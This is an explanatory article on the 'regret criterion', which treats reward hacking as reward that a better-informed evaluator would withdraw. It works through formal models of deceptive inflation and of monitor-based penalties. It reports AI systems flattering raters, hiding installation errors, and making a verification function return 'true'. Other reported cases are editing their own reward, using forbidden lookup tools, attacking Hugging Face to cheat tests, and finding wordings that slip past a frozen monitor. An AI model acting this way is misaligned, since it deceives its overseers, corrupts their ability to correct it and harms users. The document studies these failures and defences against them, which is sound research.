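# The regret criterion: reward hacking as reward an informed evaluator would withdraw

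## What it means for an evaluator to withdraw a reward

The regret criterion is a test of whether a reward given to an AI system in training was legitimate. Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they do, and a system can earn a high score for work that the evaluator would mark down after a closer look. The criterion classes such a score as illegitimate, and a system that earns one by exploiting a fault in the scoring is *reward hacking*. One advantage of the test is that nobody has to define good work in advance. Applying it requires only that the same evaluator judge the work again under better conditions, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which conditions count as better.

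### Reward and its stand-ins

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number attached to a piece of behaviour, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for a chatbot. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates the response, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The evaluator is the person, group of people or model that supplies the rating.

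Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and rating an answer is easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. So people compare outputs, developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons, and the reward model scores the system's outputs during training. Its scores approximate the raters' opinions at the time they made the comparisons, and those opinions are themselves only a proxy for quality.

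A score of this kind is a proxy reward, which is the reward actually given in place of what the designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code. In RLHF, the reward model learns from approval, so a system can exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively", in the words of *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

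In 1902 the government of Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail, and people began farming rats for their tails. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues use this case to introduce reward hacking in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The standard machine example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess can close its eyes. If the robot instead earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make new ones to clean up.

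People use the term "reward hacking" loosely. The forum essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a training reward from cheating on a task set in a prompt, which need not involve a training reward. The regret criterion fits the training case most directly, since it requires a reward that can be withdrawn. But a user who retracts praise for a finished job is in much the same position as an evaluator who withdraws a training reward.

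### From flattery to tampering

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw says that reward hacking is something "you kind of know" when you see it. This intuition is good enough for a case like a robot with its eyes shut, but it is less reliable across the range of behaviour that people now call reward hacking.

Flattery of the rater, which researchers call sycophancy, is at the mild end. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found the word applied to agreeing with a user's false claim, to excessive praise and to holding back a correction. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gives the example of a model that rates a user's poem highly after noting in its private reasoning that the poem is bad.

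A system can also earn reward by concealing a fault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user will never see them. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, the assistant earns more for a failed installation if it hides the error than if it shows it. A system can conceal a fault without planning to. Rogero recounts an early case in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball earned approval by hovering in front of it, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. Simple learning algorithms found such behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it.

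In the most extreme cases, the system alters the measurement itself. During one training run, Baker and colleagues caught a coding agent reasoning that it could get past the tests by making a verification function always return "true". A system with access to its own training code could go further and edit the reward, which Anthropic compares to an employee hacking the payroll to add a zero to their salary. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from political flattery to falsifying a checklist, and then gave it a copy of its own code. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without that training never tried to in 100,000 trials. The setting was artificial, and the researchers had rewarded dishonesty on purpose, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. More recent cases occurred without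 such staging. In July 2026, as Rogero reports, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on the model repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

What the evaluator lacks differs from case to case. Someone from whom an error message was hidden lacks a fact. The flattered poet may already have every relevant fact and need only some distance from the compliment. When the reward function has been edited, the evaluator never made the judgment that the number is supposed to record, so "withdrawing" the reward means disowning that number. A single test that covers all these cases has to allow a fairly wide range of things to prompt the second judgment.

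### The criterion in three parts

Stated in full, the regret criterion has three conditions:

1. An evaluator gave a reward for some behaviour.
2. The evaluator judges the same behaviour again with more information or more reflection. This may really happen, or someone may only work out what the evaluator would conclude.
3. The evaluator lowers or revokes the reward because of something learned about that behaviour.

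*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains an early idea related to this test. In its cleaning robot example, the designers want to maximize something like the user's happiness after a few hours spent inspecting the office. That inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example, so they rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy when walking in. The paper notes that thorough oversight might reveal that the hacks these signals reward are undesirable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) frames the idea in terms of approval instead, from the AI's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it."

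Take a rater who scores summaries out of 10. The labelling instructions in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) separate coherence, which a labeller judges while ignoring the original passage, from accuracy, which the labeller judges against it. Those in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise include a check on whether the summary contains the same information as the original post. Suppose that the rater is in a hurry and skips the source, a report on a drug trial. Summary A is fluent and announces that the drug works. It gets a 9. Then the rater reads the report, finds that the benefit had vanished after six months, and changes the score to 3. Writing $r_0$ for the first score and $r_1$ for the second, the withdrawal is

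$$r_0 - r_1 = 9 - 3 = 6.$$

All three conditions hold. The rater gave a reward, reread the summary alongside the source, and took back six points because of what it had left out.

A second summary, B, is plainer, mentions the vanished benefit, and gets a 6 on both readings. The rater prefers A by three points on the first reading and B by three on the second. Because the reward model in RLHF learns from comparisons, the hurried judgments push training towards A and the careful ones towards B. If A had dropped only from 9 to 7, the rater would still have withdrawn two points, but A would have stayed ahead and the comparison would still have pushed training towards it. Scrutiny can therefore change a *score* without changing a *preference*, and anyone stating the criterion has to specify which change it is about.

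If an informed evaluator lowers a single score from 9 to 3, that isn't enough to establish reward hacking, because the model may have just misread a table. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, excludes ordinary errors and incomplete work from reward hacking unless the system uses them to influence the evaluation. That exclusion seems roughly right. A withdrawal shows that the behaviour didn't deserve its reward. To call it hacking, we also need a reason to think the high score came from exploiting the gap in checking, for instance that training on hurried ratings has made confident omissions more common.

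Sometimes an evaluator actually makes the second judgment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in small trials appeared to like the result, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. The company completed the release on a Friday, saw over the weekend that the model was flattering people and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and began restoring the old version on the Monday. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

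Whether that counts as a withdrawal under the criterion depends on who the evaluator was. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the users who had clicked thumbs-up changed their minds. OpenAI did change its mind, and it is the more natural choice of evaluator because it had decided how much those clicks should count. But it withdrew a product, and the reward only by implication. A case from 2026 fits the criterion's wording better. According to Rogero, OpenAI had built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it began mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company then removed the reward signal that favoured them.

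### Two senses of "regret"

In reinforcement learning theory, "regret" already has a meaning, and it isn't this one. There it is a shortfall: the value of the best available option minus the value of the option taken. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses a definition of this form, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(a) = \max_b V(b) - V(a).$$

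Technical regret can be large even if nobody feels regret or changes their mind. Suppose that the best summary the model could have written would score 8 with a rater who has read the source. Summary B, which scores 6, then has a technical regret of 2, even though no one withdraws any points from it. Summary A has a technical regret of 5. If we measure value by the hurried scores instead, and 9 is the highest possible, A's technical regret is zero. A perfect hack always has zero technical regret when the proxy reward measures value, which is a problem for anyone who confuses the two senses of regret.

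Both senses appear in closely related work. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) uses the technical sense to work out how much a laboratory could lose by acting on a choice made with an imperfect simulator, metric or judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the everyday sense in its "regret rate", which measures how often people regret a decision they made after talking to a chatbot. Even the everyday sense isn't quite the same as withdrawing a reward, because a shopper can regret buying a television and still think the chatbot gave fair advice.

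### Withdrawals for other reasons

The word "because" in the third condition excludes reductions that aren't caused by what the evaluator learns about the work. Suppose the rater hasn't read any source but has come to dislike long sentences, and lowers summary A's score from 9 to 7. Or suppose the firm that pays for the ratings cuts its budget and halves every bonus. The reward falls in both cases, but neither fall is evidence that the summary exploited anything. One rough check is to re-score some honest work at the same time. A change of taste or budget will usually lower the reward for comparable honest work too, while the discovery that A left out the main finding lowers only A's reward.

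*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control of their own decisions when they use chatbots, includes instructions for classifying what users say. Regret counts only if the user connects it to having acted under the AI's influence. Regret that the user blames on a human adviser or on life circumstances does not count, and neither does regret about a factual error. The regret criterion also needs to separate regret by cause, but with a different dividing line, since discovering a factual error in the output can justify withdrawing a reward.

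An agent's conduct can also justify withdrawing a reward, even when its output is fine. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), participants delegated five tasks to a general-purpose AI agent and generally rated its output as successful, with averages of at least 4.30 on four tasks and 3.70 on the other. Some still regretted delegating because the agent had acted without authorization. One had initiated sending a message themselves but expected the agent to pause before the irreversible step. Such a person might withdraw a score for the whole episode but would keep a score for the finished document.

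### One name, four versions

"Regret criterion" is a descriptive name for a family of definitions, and it has no established author. These definitions all depend on the evaluator changing their mind. Other definitions, such as the one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), compare the proxy with a true reward function and need no second judgment.

The family has four main versions, which differ in what the evaluator has gained by the second judgment. In the first, nothing is hidden, so the evaluator sees everything the system did, including the error message that the assistant kept off the screen in Lang and colleagues' example. In the second, the evaluator also knows the consequences of the behaviour, like the customer in Liang and colleagues who is pleased with optimistic shopping advice and then regrets the purchase. In the third, called informed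 oversight, the evaluator knows everything the system knew that bears on the quality of its output. The reference article *Informed oversight* directs readers to the researcher Paul Christiano on this condition. In the fourth, the evaluator can also think for as long as the question requires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a goal for human oversight of superhuman systems, which is to produce feedback as good as this evaluator's.

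## The same evaluator with nothing hidden

The simplest way to improve an evaluator's position is to show them more. Suppose the person who scored an episode keeps the same values and standards but now sees everything that happened, including every command the system ran, every file it changed, and every error it suppressed. If they then lower the score, the newly revealed facts must be the reason, because nothing else has changed. On this version of the regret criterion, a reward is illegitimate to the extent that the same evaluator would have withheld it with a complete view of the episode.

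Evaluators rarely see everything that a system did or caused. Lang and colleagues call this partial observability, and their everyday example is people who click thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer without having seen the web pages the model read to produce it. They work out mathematically how the unseen part affects the reward. Their model gives every episode two values, one for what the evaluator thinks it was worth and one for what it was really worth by that evaluator's own values. The difference between the two is the reward that an informed evaluator would withdraw, although Lang and colleagues don't present their model as a regret criterion and it doesn't include a step where reward is withdrawn.

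### The estimate and the truth

In the model, an episode is a sequence of states $\vec{s} = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$, each of which is a full description of the agent's environment at one moment. The evaluator's values attach a reward $R(s)$ to every state, and the episode's true return is

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The sum ends when the episode does, which leaves out whatever happens to the user afterwards, as Liang and colleagues object.

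The evaluator sees only an observation $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. From it they form a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each sequence of events that might lie behind the log. Their estimate of the episode's worth is the average true return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}').$$

The estimate and the truth use the same $G$, so the values stay fixed and only the facts differ. $B$ can be any probability distribution, even a poorly calibrated one, so the model covers both gullible and suspicious evaluators.

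Lang and colleagues then define two errors for each episode:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})).$$

The overestimation error $E^+$ is the reward an episode would lose under full observation, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the reward it would gain. At most one is above zero in any episode. For the drug-trial summary that scored 9 on a hurried reading and 3 on an informed one, $E^+$ is 6 and $E^-$ is 0.

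To connect these errors to training, the authors assume that an evaluator comparing two episodes tends to choose the one with the higher estimated return, and chooses it more reliably as the difference grows (the technical term is *Boltzmann-rational*). They concede that this is false of real people, but call the assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. A standard RLHF system treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If observations are also deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the system recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of the intended $G$.

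A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average of $G$ over the episodes that the policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the same episodes. RLHF therefore selects for a high $J_{\text{obs}}$ rather than the high $J$ that the evaluator wants.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

This can produce two kinds of bad policy. Their definitions both compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the bars denote averages over a policy's episodes.

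- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the policy by more, and it scores better in training.
- *Overjustification*: $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but it is really worse.

An agent overjustifies when it does less useful work in order to inform the evaluator. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour going through the old work in detail, the advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

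Their main theorem applies when observations are deterministic. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is truly best but doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ be one that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly best. Then, relative to $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any single episode $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, and averaging over a policy's episodes gives

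$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The policy that training selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher $\bar{E}^+$ or a lower $\bar{E}^-$. If $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also higher. If $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its $J$ is also lower.

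The regret criterion distinguishes deceptive inflation from overjustification regardless of what the agent intends or whether it has intentions at all. Deceptive inflation produces reward that a fully observing evaluator would withdraw. Overjustification on its own needn't produce any such reward, because the evaluator has a correct view of what the agent did. The mistake is the low score that some better behaviour would have received.

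### The hidden installation error, with numbers

The software assistant that hides error messages shows both failures. Its job is to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It can attempt CUDA with normal logging, attempt it with a command that discards error messages, or stop after the drivers. The evaluator reads only the log. Let $r \ge 0$ be how much more the evaluator would mind a concealed failure than an unconcealed one. Let $p_H$ be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA.

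| What happened after the drivers | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | none | −4 − r | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| Assistant stopped | none | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |

The last two rows have the same log, so they must have the same estimate. With $r = 1$ and $p_H = 0.5$, the evaluator averages −5 and 1 to get −2. This overestimates the hidden failure by 3 and underestimates the honest stop by 3. It also ranks the hidden failure above a visible one, which gets −4.

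In general, hiding errors beats showing them whenever $1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4$, which rearranges to

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is five sixths, so an evaluator who suspects a cover-up four times out of five will still reward cover-ups on average. Only a stronger dislike of concealment lowers the threshold, which falls to one half at $r = 5$.

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. Attempting it with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator's estimate is also 3.5. Attempting it with errors hidden is worth 3, but the evaluator estimates 4.5. Training selects the hiding policy, whose average overestimation error is 1.5. This is deceptive inflation, and an evaluator who saw the full episodes would withdraw the extra 1.5.

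If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. A very suspicious evaluator, with $p_H = 0.9$, sees stopping as a probable cover-up and estimates its return at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA has an expected return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. So training teaches the assistant to make an open attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't making one in secret. This is overjustification, and an evaluator who saw everything would not withdraw any of the reward.

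A less suspicious evaluator still wouldn't favor stopping. An attempt with errors hidden either leaves the same log as stopping or produces a visible success, so it looks better than stopping as long as success is possible, whatever the evaluator believes about a log that shows neither errors nor success.

In a companion example, the assistant installs Python and then the package NumPy, whose installer logs errors but is silent on success. A verbose setting makes it report success too, but in a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. In training, the assistant does best by never attempting NumPy if the evaluator optimistically reads silence as success, and by using the verbose setting if the evaluator is too sceptical.

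Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated evaluator and $r = 1$. They compared standard RLHF with a learner that knew exactly what the evaluator saw and believed. In the table, "belief" for CUDA is the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure, and for NumPy it is the evaluator's confidence that silence means success.

| Task | Chance of success | Belief | Learner | Learned behaviour | Average E⁺ | Average E⁻ | Failure | Best policy? |
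|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 | standard | hides errors | 1.5 | 0 | inflation | no |
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 | aware | hides errors | 1.5 | 0 | inflation | no |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 | standard | attempts openly | 0 | 0 | overjustification | no |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 | aware | stops | 0 | 5.4 | none | yes |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 | standard | stops | 4.5 | 0 | both | no |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 | aware | installs quietly | 0 | 0.25 | none | yes |
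| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 | standard | installs verbosely | 0 | 0 | overjustification | no |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 | aware | installs quietly | 0 | 2.25 | none | yes |

The standard learner failed in all four settings, and the aware learner found the best policy in three. In each of those three, the evaluator underestimates the best policy. The experiments used calculated choice probabilities for 28 pairs of episodes, with no human ratings, and ten training runs gave the same policy every time. The results confirm the algebra but don't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

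Rating more cleverly doesn't always work either. In another of the paper's examples, two outcomes look identical, and the action that leads to the better one sometimes produces a third outcome instead. No matter how the evaluator states their preferences, training has to treat the two identical-looking outcomes as equally good, so it never favours the less reliable action, even though that action is best.

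### Episodes, policies or comparisons

A positive overestimation error doesn't necessarily indicate a hack, nor does a zero error necessarily indicate good work. Lang and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses among four actions, a, b, c and d, each of which normally leads to an outcome of the same name. The evaluator can't tell outcome a from outcome b, or c from d, and treats the two outcomes in each pair as equally likely.

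The paper gives only the order of the values, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0, and action a misfires half the time, producing outcome d. Action a is then worth 5 on average, so action b, worth 6, is the best choice. Training selects b because b looks worth 8 and a looks worth 4.5. An evaluator with a full view would still lower b's reward by two points, even though the agent did what the evaluator would have wanted.

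The opposite case is just as easy to build. Let outcome a be worth 10, b −100, c 6 and d 4, and let action d occasionally lead to b. The evaluator can't distinguish a from b, so it gives both a very low score. Training selects c, which looks worth 5 but is worth 6. Full observation would *raise* the reward for c, even though the agent passed up an action worth 10.

Luck causes a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes starts in a very bad state through no fault of the agent. The agent could collect some extra reward in a way that would reveal the bad start, but training teaches it to skip that reward because the log then looks like one from a better start. An evaluator with a full view would lower the score, mostly because of the bad start and only partly because of what the agent did. The regret criterion's third condition, that the withdrawal be due to something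 learned about the behaviour, has to separate these two causes.

The evaluator's errors also cancel on average if it knows the agent's policy exactly, knows how the environment works and updates its beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues, who describe these conditions as unrealistic, prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$. The evaluator's beliefs match the real frequencies, so its estimates are right on average even if the log contains very little information. Estimates for individual episodes can still be wrong. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to stop after the drivers or to attempt CUDA with errors hidden, and half its attempts succeed. A quarter of all episodes are then hidden failures worth −5, and half are honest stops worth 1. An evaluator who knows all this gives every silent log a score of −1, which overestimates each hidden failure by 4 and underestimates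 each honest stop by 2. These errors cancel over many episodes, but an evaluator with a full view would still withdraw reward from one episode in four.

So it matters what the criterion applies to. Single episodes are the easiest to audit, because the auditor only has to show the evaluator the whole record and see whether the score drops. A drop shows that a particular reward was undeserved, which is worth knowing, but this test is too strict as a criterion because it would also count action b in the first four-action example as reward hacking. Using only a policy's average net error is too lenient, because it would not count the coin-tossing assistant as reward hacking even though a quarter of its episodes conceal a failure.

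Comparing policies seems the best fit for reward hacking, because training works by preferring one policy to another. The test is then whether full observation would reverse the preference. It would for the assistant that hides errors, which scores 4.5 against 3.5 on the log but 3 against 3.5 on the facts, though not for action b, which stays ahead of action a once everything is known. The definition of deceptive inflation also compares policies, but it doesn't require the inflated policy to be worse, so action b satisfies it relative to action a despite being better. Adding the condition $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would exclude that case. The amended definition would also separate deceptive inflation from pure overjustification, which reverses a preference too but is hard to call hacking when the agent has concealed nothing.

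The theorem uses the truly best policy as its reference, but no developer has that policy. In practice, developers would have to use an earlier version of the model or an alternative that someone has thought of, and a hack might escape notice because nobody supplied a policy that beats it.

### What the ratings leave open

Showing evaluators everything takes a lot of work. A developer could instead try to calculate the informed verdict from ratings already collected and a good model of what the evaluators saw and believed. The aware learner in the table does this, and its failure in the second row was not due to chance.

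Suppose that the developer knows $B$ exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all of the evaluator's choices if and only if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a harmless constant. The kernel $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. The image $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The overlap between them is what the authors call the *ambiguity*. If it contains anything besides zero, several different sets of values would have led to identical ratings, and no amount of further rating on the same terms can tell them apart.

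The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding error messages, and the evaluator values both versions at 11. Suppose the evaluator, on seeing a success, thinks the two versions equally likely. Someone who valued the version with discarded errors at 16 and the version without at 6 would also average 11 and give the same ratings. A learner that settles on those values will discard error messages every time. The theory predicts the same sort of ambiguity in the row where the aware learner did find the best CUDA policy, and the authors attribute that success to luck.

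The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example. An agent that stops after Python leaves the same log as one that installs NumPy quietly, so the ratings of that log give only the average value of the two. But rewards belong to states, and the states involved in stopping also occur in episodes with unambiguous logs. A learner can work out the value of stopping from those episodes, then use the average to find the value of a quiet installation.

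For the regret criterion, this means that the question "what would this evaluator say with nothing hidden?" can have a definite answer that existing ratings don't contain. Somebody then has to show the evaluator at least some complete episodes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full-view judgments, which take more effort, with many easier partial ones, or letting evaluators question the system about whatever matters to the reward, though making the answers reliable is an unsolved problem. Small errors in the developer's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if the ratings leave no ambiguity about those values. When ambiguity remains, some value functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

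Another difficulty is that nobody holds a probability distribution over every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces this distribution with beliefs about *features*, the higher-level properties of an episode that a person cares about. The evaluator likes or dislikes each feature to some degree, and the return is the sum of these degrees, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. In the example of the simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball, a developer who knows that the observer believed the claw had grasped the ball can treat the observer's approval as evidence in favour of grasping, and can credit the approval to grasping in training. The ambiguity again disappears under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that the evaluator's beliefs across all observations are varied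 enough that every feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed in. This still requires a model of what evaluators believe, and the paper's proposal to build one from the internal representations of large AI models is preliminary.

### Paying a monitor to look

Another approach is to have something read the whole record and penalize the agent for what it finds. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) posit an ideal evaluator who scores the complete trajectory (everything the agent did and what resulted). The actual evaluator scores only a partial observation. The paper calls $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, the observed return minus the true return, a policy's *evaluation error*. A worse policy can look best to the actual evaluator only if its evaluation error exceeds the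 best policy's by at least as much as its true return falls short. For the assistant that hides CUDA errors, the evaluation error is 1.5 higher than the best policy's and the true return is 0.5 lower.

Nobody ever consults the ideal evaluator. Training is instead a game between the agent and a *monitor*, a language model that reads the full trajectory $\tau$ and writes a critique $k$ of any deception in it. A fixed *verifier*, also a language model, checks the critique and gives it a score $V$. The score is $+c$ if the critique correctly exposes deception and 0 if it correctly reports none. Any other critique, including a false accusation or a missed deception, gets $-c$. The monitor's payoff is $V$, and the agent's is

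$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V,$$

where $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the reward from the partial view and $\lambda$ sets the size of the fine.

In equilibrium, the monitor writes the highest-scoring critique of every possible trajectory, and the agent chooses its policy in anticipation. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is free of deception if the verifier is perfect, at least one of the best policies is honest, and every deceptive policy $\pi$ satisfies

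$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\max_k V(\tau, k)\Big] > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*),$$

where $\Delta$ is the evaluation error and $\pi^*$ is the honest best policy. In words, the expected fine must exceed the extra evaluation error. In the CUDA example half of the hiding policy's episodes contain a concealed failure. With $c = 1$, any $\lambda$ above 3 meets the condition. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary. The hiding policy leads by only one point on the log, so a $\lambda$ above 2 would already make it unprofitable.)

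Withdrawing the reward means taking back exactly the overestimate, which requires knowing what the episode was really worth, whereas a fine only needs to be large enough. The scheme can therefore be used where the true return is unknown, but the theorem's guarantee is limited because nothing in the agent's payoff raises the score of honest work that the evaluator underestimates. When CUDA nearly always fails and the evaluator is suspicious, the fine would stop the assistant from hiding errors, but the assistant would go back to attempting CUDA and leaving the errors visible.

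Real verifiers make mistakes. A correct critique should score at least $c$ more than an incorrect one, but a verifier whose expected scores are off by at most $\varepsilon$ can shrink that margin by up to $2\varepsilon$. The monitor still has an incentive to be truthful if $\varepsilon < c/2$. The guarantee for the agent also holds if the condition on the fine is adjusted to account for the error. To keep $\varepsilon$ small, the monitor must quote the suspect behaviour and the evidence word for word and explain how they are connected. A string search confirms that the quotations are real, so the verifier judges only whether the evidence supports the charge.

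Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- In a role-play, the agent has a private work log of some past misconduct, such as deliberately miscalculating a client's tax returns to trigger an audit. The client asks why the audit happened.
- In a question-answering task, the agent can search the web, but it also has an "Insider Lookup" that returns the correct answer and that the documentation puts off limits.
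- In a simulated shop with about 1.18 million products, two restricted tools make it much easier to find the right item.

The agents were three small open models, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B also served as the verifier. Reinforcement learning on task reward alone led the agents to use the forbidden lookup in 99.7% to 100% of episodes. In the table below, the number before each arrow is the best result from any alternative, including the untrained model, and the number after it is the game's result.

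| Model | Deception in role-play (%) | Correct answers without the lookup (%) | Successful purchases without restricted tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 60.4 → 6.3 | 21.3 → 38.2 | 17.2 → 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4 → 9.4 | 27.6 → 46.8 | 15.6 → 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1 → 7.2 | 37.6 → 47.4 | 80.5 → 85.9 |

Use of the lookup fell to 0.0% for all three models. A weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did about as well against the Qwen3-8B agent, with 5.6% deception in the role-play. When the researchers froze the monitor, results were much less reliable, because agents found wordings it missed and training reinforced those wordings. GPT-5.6-sol graded deception in the role-play and agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

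The verifier results fit the theory fairly well. Without the string search, the verifier wrongly approved about half of the critiques it should have rejected. Without step-by-step reasoning, it rejected 87% of those it should have approved. The estimated error was above $c/2$ in both cases, and the agent went back to the lookup almost every time. With the full design, the estimate was between $0.18c$ and $0.49c$, depending on the verifier model, and the agent almost never used the lookup. These estimates are twice the larger of the two error rates, so they describe typical performance. The theorem requires a bound on the worst case.

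The role-play also exposes a weakness in the idea of an evaluator with nothing hidden. The task reward came from a reward model that received the complete record, including the private work log and the agent's reasoning. It could still give high scores to cover-ups, so seeing everything didn't make the evaluator withdraw the reward. Gemma trained on that reward alone scored 1.80 and deceived the client in 93.4% of cases. After the game, it scored −0.15 and deceived in 6.3%. The effect varied by model, and the same reward reduced Qwen3-8B's deception from 69.0% to 30.9%.

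Lang and Forré distinguish three reasons why an evaluator's score can differ from the true return. The evaluator may not see the whole episode. They may see all of it but be unable to judge it, as with a proof attempt too hard for them to check. Or they may judge every feature correctly but be unable to say how much each one matters to them. Showing the evaluator everything solves only the first problem. It doesn't tell them what the agent worked out by reasoning or help them check a proof they can't follow.

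## The same evaluator after the consequences are known

In the second version of the regret criterion, the evaluator scores the behaviour again after seeing what it led to, and the original reward is legitimate only if they stand by it. Even a complete record of the episode can't show these later consequences, so someone who has read a customer's whole conversation with a shopping chatbot still has to guess whether the customer will like the television. If the customer gives the chatbot five stars, but wants to withdraw them after finding at home that the television lacks the one feature they asked for, the five stars were not a legitimate reward.

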